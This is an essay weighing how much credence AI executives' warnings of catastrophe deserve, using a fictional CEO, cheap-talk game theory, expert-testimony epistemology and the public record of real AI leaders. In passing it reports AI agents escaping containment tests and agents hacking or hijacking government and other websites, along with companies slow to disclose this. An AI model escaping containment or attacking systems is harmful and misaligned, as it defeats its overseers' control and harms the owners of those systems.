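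Whistleblowers also differ from executives in what they risk. The European Union says the underlying reason for protecting whistleblowers is their "economic vulnerability", since they depend for work on the people they expose. Guja and Halet both lost their jobs, and Halet was also convicted of a crime. Lind runs her company and expects to gain $20 million from her testimony. She decides which tests the company runs and which results it publishes, while a whistleblower typically reveals what someone else has decided to hide. Halet's documents embarrassed his employer and its clients, but a warning that AI could overpower humanity may flatter a company that builds AI.

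Whistleblowers and AI executives also usually disclose different kinds of information. A whistleblower tends to report something that has already happened, such as a secret payment, and investigators can check the bank records. Reasonable belief is a workable test in such cases, but it is much harder to apply to forecasts about AI, because informed people reach very different estimates from the same evidence. The directive does cover breaches that are "very likely to take place", but a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe isn't very likely, and building a dangerous system may not breach any law.

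Still, an executive can be a whistleblower. The directive covers shareholders and members of management, who may be blacklisted or have their reputations damaged in retaliation. Suppose Lind's board ordered her to conceal the February escape, and she reported it to a regulator in an EU country. If concealing it broke EU law, the directive could protect her even if she also hoped the scandal would help her buy out the other shareholders. Unlike in her March testimony, she would be disclosing something against the wishes of people who could remove her.

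Employees such as Coxon are closer to the usual case, although his resignation post was largely an opinion about the industry. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, protects certain employees of the largest developers who report dangers at their company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Legislators based the test on belief, as the European Union had done, so employees don't have to prove that they have no grudge or shares in a rival.

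If Lind's committee judged her testimony by the standard for registration statements, her wish for a good share price in June wouldn't count against her by itself. The committee would ask what basis she had for saying "one in ten", and whether leaving out anything, such as the February escape, made her account of her own agents misleading.

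## How far should listeners discount an interested warning?

The legislators can't know what Lind really thinks, and few of them could check her engineers' work. They know that she sells AI agents and that her shares go on sale in June. They have to decide how much her "one in ten" should change their view of the danger, and they have many options between accepting the figure and ignoring it.

### Her word and her evidence

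Suppose Lind gives the committee her estimate and also hands over the logs of last year's forty containment tests, in which an agent escaped six times. A legislator objects that she has a motive to say this because a share sale is coming. His objection gives the committee a reason to doubt her estimate, for which they have only her judgment to go on, but no reason to think the logs record a different number of escapes.

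An *ad hominem* argument answers a claim by attacking the person who made it. In the *circumstantial* version, as the philosopher David Hitchcock explains in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the attacker alleges that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind the other person's position. The *genetic fallacy* is the broader mistake of judging whether a belief is true only by where it came from. For example, someone who learned from a manufacturer's advertisement that smoke alarms save lives would still have a true belief. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* gives fallacious and non-fallacious examples of both kinds of argument.

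Textbooks usually treat the circumstantial ad hominem as a fallacy, but Hitchcock thinks there is no such fallacy. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, he points out that someone who doubts a claim made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not to an argument. Lind gave no argument for the estimate, so the muttering legislator's doubt isn't a bad refutation of one. According to Scientific American, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton held that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when a person's character bears on the point at issue. On either view, the legislators may cite the June sale against Lind's estimate, but not against an argument whose premises and reasoning they can check for themselves.

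Few arguments about AI are like that, because the speaker usually chose the evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, against 5 percent for studies sponsored by drug companies. The company studies may all have been accurate, because the companies may have tested more promising drugs or not published disappointing results. But a reader who trusts the numbers in a study still has good reason to ask who funded it and what else they tested. Lind's interest can't change the six escapes in her logs, but it is a reason to ask whether her engineers designed the forty tests to be unusually hard.

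Goldman, an American philosopher, was writing about people in the legislators' position, who must choose between experts without being experts themselves. He calls a statement *esoteric* if its truth is out of their reach and *exoteric* if they can check it. Legislators may understand every word of Lind's claim that today's controls will fail against tomorrow's agents and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help them:

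- the arguments that the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- the experts' credentials and standing
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Interest is therefore worth considering, but it is only one of five considerations, and it is most useful when only one side has an interest. If Lind faces a chip maker who calls the warnings "made up", both witnesses have an interest. Guerrero, another philosopher who writes about trust in experts, asks what people should do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody knows which ones are. He notes that lacking a good reason to trust someone's sincerity isn't always the same as having a good reason to distrust it. A legislator with no reason to trust either witness should give little weight to what either says, but he shouldn't conclude that the danger is small because Lind says it is large.

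### A hundred executives

Probability theory shows how much an executive's possible gain should reduce the weight of a warning. Suppose a listener considers a hundred executives in Lind's position and thinks, before any of them speaks, that half believe the danger is serious. He expects 80 percent of the believers to issue a warning, and 20 percent of the others, who might do it for attention. That makes 40 sincere warnings and 10 insincere ones, so an executive who warns has an 80 percent chance of believing the danger is serious.

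Now suppose that warnings raise share prices, and 60 percent of the non-believers give one. The listener hears 40 sincere warnings and 30 insincere ones, so the chance that a speaker believes her own warning falls to about 57 percent. If non-believers warn as often as believers do, the chance is 50 percent, the same as before the listener heard the warning.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how far listeners should discount an interested warning. It is how much more probable the warning is if the speaker believes the danger is serious than if the speaker does not.

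| Chance of a warning from a believer | Chance of a warning from a non-believer | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a speaker who warns believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

The figures are invented, but they show that a critic can dismiss a warning completely only by showing that executives who don't believe in the danger would warn about it as often as those who do. Showing that an executive gains from warning isn't enough, since a non-believer may have other ways to make money. Castell, for example, could reassure the banks instead. A gain may also encourage believers to speak. If it raised the share of believers who warn from 80 to 95 percent, while 60 percent of non-believers warned, the chance that an executive who warns believes in the danger would be 61 percent rather than 57.

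No matter how much an executive gains from a warning, the warning is evidence of lying only if executives who don't believe it are *more* likely to give it than those who do. That could happen if, for example, worried executives mostly kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, but that claim would need separate evidence.

The discount also matters less to a listener who already knows something about the speaker. Suppose he has read letters in which she described the same fears years before she had a company, and thinks it 90 percent likely that she believes in the danger. In the case where warnings raise share prices, hearing one raises his estimate only to 92 percent. The interest she had in June makes this warning nearly worthless as evidence of what she believes, but the letters had already given him strong evidence.

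### From what she believes to what is true

The legislators care about Lind's beliefs mainly because she may be right. The danger counts as serious here if a careful expert with nothing to gain would put the chance of disaster at one in twenty or more. A legislator starts out thinking the danger is as likely to be serious as not. He also thinks an executive will believe in the danger 70 percent of the time if it is serious and 30 percent of the time if it isn't.

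If he were certain that Lind believed her warning, he should now think it 70 percent likely that the danger is serious. If he is only 80 percent sure of her, the figure is 62 percent (0.8 × 70 plus 0.2 × 30). If the share sale has reduced his confidence in her sincerity to 57 percent, it is 53 percent. (These sums assume that her warning carries no information beyond what it reveals about her belief.)

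Money can also distort what Lind believes. Suppose the legislator is still 80 percent sure that she is sincere, but he thinks two years of speeches and dealings with bankers have left executives like her poor judges, who believe in the danger 55 percent of the time if it is serious and 45 percent if it isn't. He again ends up at 53 percent. So a warning from a fairly trustworthy speaker with poor judgment can shift his estimate as little as one from a better judge who may be lying. Arguments over whether AI executives "really believe it" therefore settle less than both sides suppose, because even proof of sincerity would have raised his estimate only to 70 percent with the better judge and 55 percent with the poorer one.

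### What a biased speaker can still convey

Lind also chooses how alarming to be. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that a speaker can make without penalty and a listener can't check. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and a company with one demanding post and one easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong post, she will tell the truth, and the company can believe her even though her claim is cheap talk. If the demanding post pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing.

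Critics who say that warnings from AI companies are worthless treat executives as if their interests were completely opposed to their listeners'. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between fully opposed and fully shared interests, where speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

In the standard example, the danger is a number from 0 to 1 that measures its seriousness, not the probability of a disaster. Every value is equally likely beforehand, and only Lind knows the actual one. She makes a statement to the committee, which then sets a level of regulation from 0 to 1. The committee wants the level to match the danger. Lind wants it higher by a fixed amount, her *bias*, which everybody knows. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level it wanted and the level it gets.

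If Lind's bias is 0.1 and the danger is 0.4, she wants a level of 0.5, so she would say "0.5" to a committee that took her at her word. If the committee learned to subtract 0.1, she would say "0.6". No fixed discount would work, because she would add it to her claim in advance. Farrell and Rabin point out that her words could still mean something imprecise.

Suppose instead that the committee listens for just two statements, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Its best guess is the middle of whichever range it hears, so it sets the level at 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the danger is 0.2, Lind would like a level of 0.3. The truthful statement gets her 0.15, which is 0.15 too low. The only exaggeration available gets her 0.65, which is 0.35 too high, so she tells the truth.

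The dividing line has to be at 0.3, because there Lind wants a level of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so she is indifferent between the two statements. For a bias *b* and a dividing line *x*, her preferred level *x* + *b* must lie halfway between *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. As the bias grows, the line moves down until it reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, where the committee can learn nothing from her.

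| Lind's bias | The most that she can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact level of danger |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3 or above 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.1 or above 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing |

Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017) derives the general condition for how many ranges a given bias allows, and Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives the case for a bias of 0.1.

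At a bias of 0.1, just two statements reduce the committee's average squared error by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing. The model also suggests that listeners should treat an interested speaker's figure as a rough category, such as "a serious danger" or "a minor one", and ignore the exact number. Listeners usually want to lower the figure instead, for example from one in ten to one in fifteen.

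The ranges also get wider towards the alarming end, so a speaker who leans towards alarm can be specific only when she says that the danger is small. The pattern is reversed for a speaker who leans towards calm. If she leans that way by 0.1, the two credible statements are "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". A chip maker with that lean would therefore be worth listening to if it said that the danger was in the top third.

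A committee could also ignore everything executives say. The executives would then have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the committee would be right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and one exists in every cheap-talk game. Ignoring executives can therefore make their statements uninformative, even where the committee could have learned something from them. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and have interests in common. Listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky shows that with these losses both sides prefer the more informative outcome, so Lind would also be better off in the model if she could convey more.

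### Two audiences and more than one danger

The model assumes that everyone knows the speaker's bias, but in the dispute over AI, critics such as Ng and Senator Moreno disagree even about the direction of that bias. The model also assumes that the speaker knows exactly how serious the danger is, and Lind doesn't.

Farrell and Rabin also assume, for convenience, that speakers lie whenever it pays, but they doubt that this is true. They cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk first reached better results than purely self-interested bargainers could in theory, apparently because some told the truth despite an incentive to lie. The basic model also has Lind speak only once, whereas a speaker may face the same listeners again. If Lind exaggerates in March and the committee finds out by September, it may not believe her next warning.

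It also covers only one danger and one question, how much regulation to impose. A speaker who only wants to cause as much alarm as possible may still be believable when she compares two dangers. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so praising both products tells the customer nothing. But he gains equally from selling either, so he can credibly say which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the customer benefits too. Similarly, if Lind profits equally from fear of cyberattacks and fear of biological weapons, the committee can trust her about which is the greater threat. It couldn't if fear of biological weapons would also lead to a ban on the open-weight models that compete with hers.

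The largest difference is that an AI executive's public statement reaches investors, customers, regulators and employees together. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, describe a company that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither can believe what the company says in private, but a statement made to both at once may be credible, because a lie that helped the company with one would hurt it with the other. They call this *mutual discipline*.

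*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several listeners. Suppose Lind wants investors to think the danger is 0.3 higher than it is, and banks to think it is 0.3 lower. She can convey nothing to either group in private, because each bias is above 0.25. If she must say the same thing to both and cares about them equally, the biases cancel out and she does best by telling the exact truth.

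Defenders could emphasize that AI executives have audiences with opposed interests, but this doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose that raising an alarm always gains an executive $20 million from investors and costs her $12 million in contracts with banks. She will raise it whether or not the danger is real, so listeners will learn nothing from her warning. Her warning becomes informative only if what she gains or loses depends on whether the danger is real. If investors would soon see through a false alarm, so that it gained her only $5 million, she would lose a net $7 million by raising one and would warn only about a real danger.

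A second audience can also prevent an otherwise honest conversation, which is how Farrell and Gibbons explain why letters of recommendation are private. Lind might be frank with a regulator in private but not with investors listening. But privacy would also let her tell the legislators "25" and a bank "5" without either finding out. A regulator could get the benefit of both arrangements by hearing her in confidence and then comparing what she said with her public statements.

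### When speaking costs money

A warning should count for more if it loses the speaker money. In another hypothetical group of two hundred executives, half again believe in the danger, but this time a warning would drive customers away. Many believers would rather keep quiet, so only 40 of the hundred speak up. Non-believers have even less reason to speak, and 5 of them do. An executive who gives a warning therefore has an 89 percent chance of believing it. The listener learns much less from silence, which lowers the chance that an executive believes in the danger from 50 to only 39 percent, since most believers are silent too.

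Psychologists have found that people tend to give more weight to a speaker who argues against his own interest. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, readers of a newspaper interview with a career criminal were unmoved when he argued for more lenient courts. When he argued for stricter courts, he was very persuasive, about as persuasive as a respected public official who said the same thing.

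In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, people read a politician's speech that favoured protecting the environment over the interests of a company. Some learned beforehand that he had a background in business, or that he was speaking to the company's supporters, and so expected him to side with the company. Others expected him to favour the environment. The speech was more persuasive to those who had expected him to side with the company.

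The researchers distinguished two suspicions that a listener may have about a speaker. *Knowledge bias* is the suspicion that the speaker's background has distorted his picture of the facts. *Reporting bias* is the suspicion that he knows the facts but won't report them honestly to this audience. Readers were more likely to think the speaker insincere when he told a friendly audience what it wanted to hear. Money can weaken Lind's warning in both ways, by distorting what she believes and what she says.

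These experiments measure what persuades people, which doesn't settle whether they ought to be persuaded. The results also depend on readers knowing what the speaker stands to gain. Everyone can see that a criminal gains from lenient courts. An AI executive who says that her own product could be catastrophic seems to be arguing against her interest, like the criminal who asks for stricter courts, and many listeners will probably trust her more for it. If Serazio and Seymour are right that such warnings advertise the product, she doesn't deserve that extra trust, because the warning serves her interest.

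An admission is less ambiguous when it doesn't also make the product look powerful. If Lind says her agent outwitted its guards and escaped, a critic can call it a boast, but if she says it sent 4,000 pensions to the wrong accounts because nobody had tested it on names with hyphens, she is admitting only to incompetence. Advertising is a less plausible motive for an executive who volunteers both kinds of failure than for one who mentions only the impressive kind.

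### What makes a signal costly enough?

Actions can also back up a warning. The economist Michael Spence, whose work Farrell and Rabin cite, studied how people reveal what they know through choices that require sacrifice. In his best-known example, a difficult degree shows an employer that an applicant is able, if less able people would find it too hard to be worth the salary. Similarly, a *costly signal* of belief in danger is an act that requires too much sacrifice to be worthwhile for someone who doesn't hold the belief.

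Suppose that being believed is worth $20 million to Lind and the same to Castell, who privately thinks the danger is close to zero. Lind delays a new model by two months, at a cost of $5 million. The delay doesn't show that she is sincere, because Castell would also pay $5 million to gain $20 million. If the delay cost $30 million, he would lose $10 million by copying it. Lind would lose the same amount of money, but she thinks the delay makes a disaster less likely, and that may be worth more than $10 million to her.

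A listener therefore needs to compare the cost of an act with what the speaker gains by being believed, because the absolute sum may be misleading. A delay that costs $100 million would be cheap advertising for a company that expects to sell $80 billion in shares. The listener also needs to subtract any other benefits of the act from its cost. If the model wasn't ready, or if the delay saved the company from an embarrassing failure, Castell might have delayed it anyway.

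Even a perfect signal shows only that Lind believes in the danger, so it can raise the legislator's estimate in the earlier example to at most 70 percent. An executive who makes no sacrifice may still believe her warning, for instance if she expects a more reckless rival to take her place.

### Checking the details

A speaker can avoid much of the discount by saying things that listeners can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. For example, a company may keep a test report secret but would be caught if it forged one.

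Under those rules, even silence can be informative. Suppose the committee knows that Lind ran forty tests and that she wants to look safe. If no agent had escaped, she would publish the results, so if she doesn't, the committee will assume that at least one did. A company with a single escape would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a company with several. The same goes for a company with two escapes, and so on, until only the company with the worst record gains nothing by publishing. But this works only if listeners know that the tests took place. The committee could conclude nothing from Lind's silence about the February escape, because it had never heard of the test.

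Forecasts can become checkable with time. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people today cannot tell whether the prediction is true, but anyone there on that day could check by looking up. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a listener who understands none of her methods still has good evidence that she knows something. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence non-experts have.

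By September 2027 anyone will be able to check Amodei's forecast about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, but he said only that it *could* happen, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. A prediction of extinction can't help build a track record. Lind could build one by telling the committee in March how many of her next forty tests she expects to end with an agent escaping, and publishing the result in September.

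Legislators can also watch how an executive handles a critic's objections. If she can answer every point the critic makes and the critic can't answer hers, Goldman thinks legislators may reasonably take that as a sign that she knows more, even if they can't judge the answers. But he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A chief executive who has given many speeches is likely to be fluent whether or not she is right.

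### A second opinion

The committee could ask someone who has nothing to gain. Suppose a legislator has heard Lind's discounted warning and now thinks it 53 percent likely that the danger is serious. A scientist with no stake in any AI company has studied the question independently, and she would agree with Lind 70 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 30 percent if it weren't. If she agrees, the legislator should raise his estimate to 72 percent. If a second, equally independent and reliable scientist also agrees, he should raise it to 86 percent.

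Agreement counts for much less when people get their opinions from each other. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from his followers, however many there are. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Another expert's agreement is useful only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. That might be because she did her own experiments, or because she tried hard to find a mistake in Lind's reasoning and failed.

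Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. This reply has some appeal because people don't usually pick their gurus at random. If many sensible people who know the field have chosen to rely on Lind, their choice may be some evidence that she is reliable. But it is evidence about her, and most of it disappears if they chose her because she pays them.

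Independent experts may be hard to find in AI, because many specialists work for the companies that issue the warnings, used to work for them, or hope to. Goldman also worries about biases that affect a whole field, as when researchers habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders to attract funding. If Lind turned out to fund the 70 percent scientist's laboratory, the legislator would have to work out how much to discount what she says as well. He can learn from surveys how many AI researchers are worried, but he would also need to know how many of them reached that view on their own.

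*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up trying to tell outsiders which expert to believe. A private citizen may be able to follow that advice by having no opinion about AI, but Lind's committee has to vote on the testing law. It can do that without settling whether the chance is one in ten. If testing costs each company $3 million a year and the danger is a disaster that kills most of humanity, a legislator who believes the tests would help may have as good a reason to vote for the law when he is 53 percent sure the danger is serious as when he is 86 percent sure.

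## What does the record show about AI executives?

Lind is fictional, so nobody can check what she said before she had a company or what she tells her colleagues in private. The heads of real AI companies have talked about the danger for more than a decade, and in that time they have delayed products, lobbied legislators and quarrelled with governments. Their conduct is evidence of whether they believe AI is dangerous and, less directly, of why they say so, though it can't show whether they are right.

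In October 2026 Scott Alexander used this record to defend AI executives. He argued in Astral Codex Ten that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false" because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

### Worried people with no company to promote

Alexander starts with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

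Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent would have been an unremarkable answer in this group, so a critic can't assume that an executive who gives such a figure arrived at it because he owns shares. But the survey is better evidence of why an executive might believe the risk is high than of why he speaks about it. Most of these researchers have presumably never asked a legislature for a law, and an executive may still do so out of self-interest. The question covered both extinction and losing control of the future, so a researcher could answer "10 percent" and think extinction itself unlikely.

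Alexander goes on to claim that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or never worked at one. The survey figures he gives don't compare those groups, and for the rest he relies on well-known individuals. He cites Hinton, who has put the chance that his invention destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and says he regrets his life's work. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only since 2023, when he quit his job at Google to talk about the danger, but giving up the job is better evidence of belief than never having had it. (The charge of "criti-hype" could be made against professors too, since an inventor whose invention might end the world has invented something very important.)

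Other people gave up more money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper.

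The people who resigned have come close to passing the reversed-incentive test, but the chief executives have stayed. A critic might ask why Amodei hasn't resigned if he agrees with Coxon. Amodei could answer that Anthropic makes the world safer, which Coxon evidently doubts. Whether someone resigns depends on what he thinks of the company as well as the danger, so staying isn't a sign that he is pretending to be worried.

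The people who left are more useful witnesses. Coxon was accusing his former bosses of recklessness, so he had no reason to flatter them, yet he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe in the danger. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile article from outside the industry, accuses Anthropic of a "commercially useful version of AI Doomerism" that helps hype its share sale, but grants that most people in the field who warn of the danger are "genuinely sincere". Both writers were describing a large group, and neither can know what Amodei himself believes. Still, saying the opposite would have helped a critic who wanted to discredit the warnings.

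Mowshowitz adds that current employees are discouraged from discussing extinction publicly, mostly by company culture and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies wouldn't silence their own staff if they wanted to spread fear as marketing. This is a good reply to the claim that every frightening remark helps sales. But a company might want the public to hear both that AI is dangerous and that the company is handling it carefully. It would then rather have the chief executive speak than a researcher who might leave out the second part. Hubinger left out roughly that part when, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he said that there is no plan.

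### Before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is stronger because it uses evidence from before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when Amodei could not have been promoting their shares. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with several people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superhuman AI for most of his career. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time.

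Amodei's own account starts later than the 2013 discussion. In his November essay, he wrote that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, "quickly" saw that AI would also bring serious risks, and got involved in work on them "as early as 2016". An executive making up a flattering past would be unlikely to leave out the earlier discussion. The transcript is better evidence that he took the question seriously than that he already held his present estimate, since people can discuss a danger at length without being convinced of it.

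By 2017, Dario Amodei was already making arguments much like those in his recent essays. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate, which is the second step of the plan he published in September 2026. OpenAI was already paying him to work on safety, so he had some interest in the subject being seen as important, but he can't have been preparing for Anthropic's share sale.

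Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a blunter early statement from Altman, who wrote on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped to found OpenAI later that year, so an unkind reader could see the post as an early attempt to recruit for it.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, contains two theories about Altman. One participant guesses that he did believe the doomsday narrative in 2015, since the book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and the view was not surprising. Another thinks his actions fit someone who used the fear to raise money, then played it down once ignoring safety became more profitable. Both could be right, because an early statement is evidence of what a person believed when he made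 it. Altman may have stopped believing it since, or he may still believe it and now have a second reason for saying so.

Altman's later statements don't settle the matter. After an outbreak of violence in 2026, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and Platformer pointed out that he and other AI chief executives had described AI in existential terms for ten years. By July he was talking of a "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner’s dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He could have believed throughout that the danger was constant and simply wanted calmer words in a violent week, or he could have been adjusting his message to the mood of the moment.

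Musk's history is harder to interpret. He was warning about AI by 2014, before he helped found OpenAI. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a moratorium and announced xAI that July. Someone who wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up would have done this, but so would someone who saw the letter fail and decided he would rather build the technology than leave it to others.

The early statements are also weaker evidence about AI than about the people who made them. People who feared AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic partly because of that fear, so these companies would have had worried leaders whether or not the fear was justified. The founders were not typical of worried people, either, since those who concluded in 2013 that nobody should build such systems don't run AI companies today.

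### In private

Several private exchanges have become public, and they offer mixed evidence. A critic's best evidence would be an email in which an executive told a colleague that the talk of extinction was meant for investors, and none of the exchanges is that clear.

In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley showed the executives how the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. In a New Yorker account of the meeting that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander adds that Amodei constantly told his colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release.

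Amodei had no customers or voters to impress at those meetings, so they are better evidence of his beliefs than any essay. They are still imperfect evidence because he was leading one faction of the company against Brockman's, and arguments about safety could also have helped him win that dispute. Hedley's story reflects worse on Brockman. On 30 November 2026, he and Altman published a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Brockman's early record doesn't support his warning the way Amodei's supports his, though Brockman may have changed his mind in nine years, and the story rests on one man's memory.

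Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He suggested a project that would belong to the world through a nonprofit but give its staff something like start-up pay if it worked, and he said they would support regulation. The email is consistent with the blog post he had published that year, and it shows both fear and ambition.

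In September 2017 Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about who should control OpenAI. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked whether building advanced AI was really his main motivation. Outsiders are unlikely to work out his motives from his speeches if two people who worked with him every day had to ask about them.

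Sutskever later testified that the conflict behind the board's 2023 attempt to remove Altman was mainly about Altman's dishonesty and management style, according to the summary in *AI 141 give us the money*. Many people had attributed the attempt to a dispute over safety. The testimony hurts Altman's credibility, but it casts doubt on his reassurances as much as on his warnings.

Some "private" statements aren't very private, because a chief executive who writes to a large staff can expect somebody to show the message to a reporter. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported from internal Slack messages that, while Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon were collapsing, Altman told employees he was trying to "save" his competitor.

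No executive in these exchanges admits that the danger is a sales pitch. This is only mild evidence that none of them thought so, because anyone who did would have good reason not to write it down, and because Musk, who runs a competitor, was looking for emails that would help him in court.

### Would the plots work?

Alexander's third argument is that the alleged plots would be incredibly dumb. He is right if the aim was to make politicians and the public like AI companies. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) found that even officials who favour AI wished the industry's leaders would stop talking about catastrophe and just build their products safely. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell the technology's value. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said nobody could trust billionaires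 to decide how to keep people safe. Mowshowitz cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development.

A plan to capture the regulators would also have started badly. President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", as Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported in September. But Democratic governors were already rushing to show that they took the warnings seriously, according to the AP report in the Los Angeles Times, so the plan might have made more sense for a company thinking about the next Congress.

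Investors reacted differently from senators. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning that news broke of the delay to its next model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The post fairly points out that a big index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei's essay did move other prices. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Traders treated the safety essay as an advertisement for Claude, whether or not Amodei meant it as one.

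So Alexander's argument works against the claim that the warnings were meant to charm the public, but it is much weaker against the claim that they were meant to impress shareholders. It also assumes that executives would have foreseen the hostility, and even clever people sometimes misjudge how a plan will be received.

If risk warnings work as advertising, a company whose agents broke into a government website should be eager to disclose it. But Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. Curi reports that the company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told her. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

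OpenAI behaved in much the same way. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears over* repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet about a swarm of agents that had hijacked a German website. In September the evaluation lab Transluce, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. A company that wanted to look dangerous could have publicized these incidents. The companies' reluctance to do so counts against the theory that fear of any kind is good for business, but it also counts against their candor, because listeners needed these facts.

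### What the warnings have cost

An executive who believes in the danger they warn about should sometimes lose money over it. In April, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview, a model that could quickly find and exploit security flaws. Amodei later estimated that the company had probably lost a good part of its several-month lead by doing this, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June.

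That would be a large sacrifice if, as Amodei estimates, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the danger in this case was hacking, and someone who thought extinction was science fiction might still refuse to release a hacking tool, if only because the victims could sue. Holding Mythos back is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes computer crime seriously, but weaker evidence that it takes the risk of extinction seriously.

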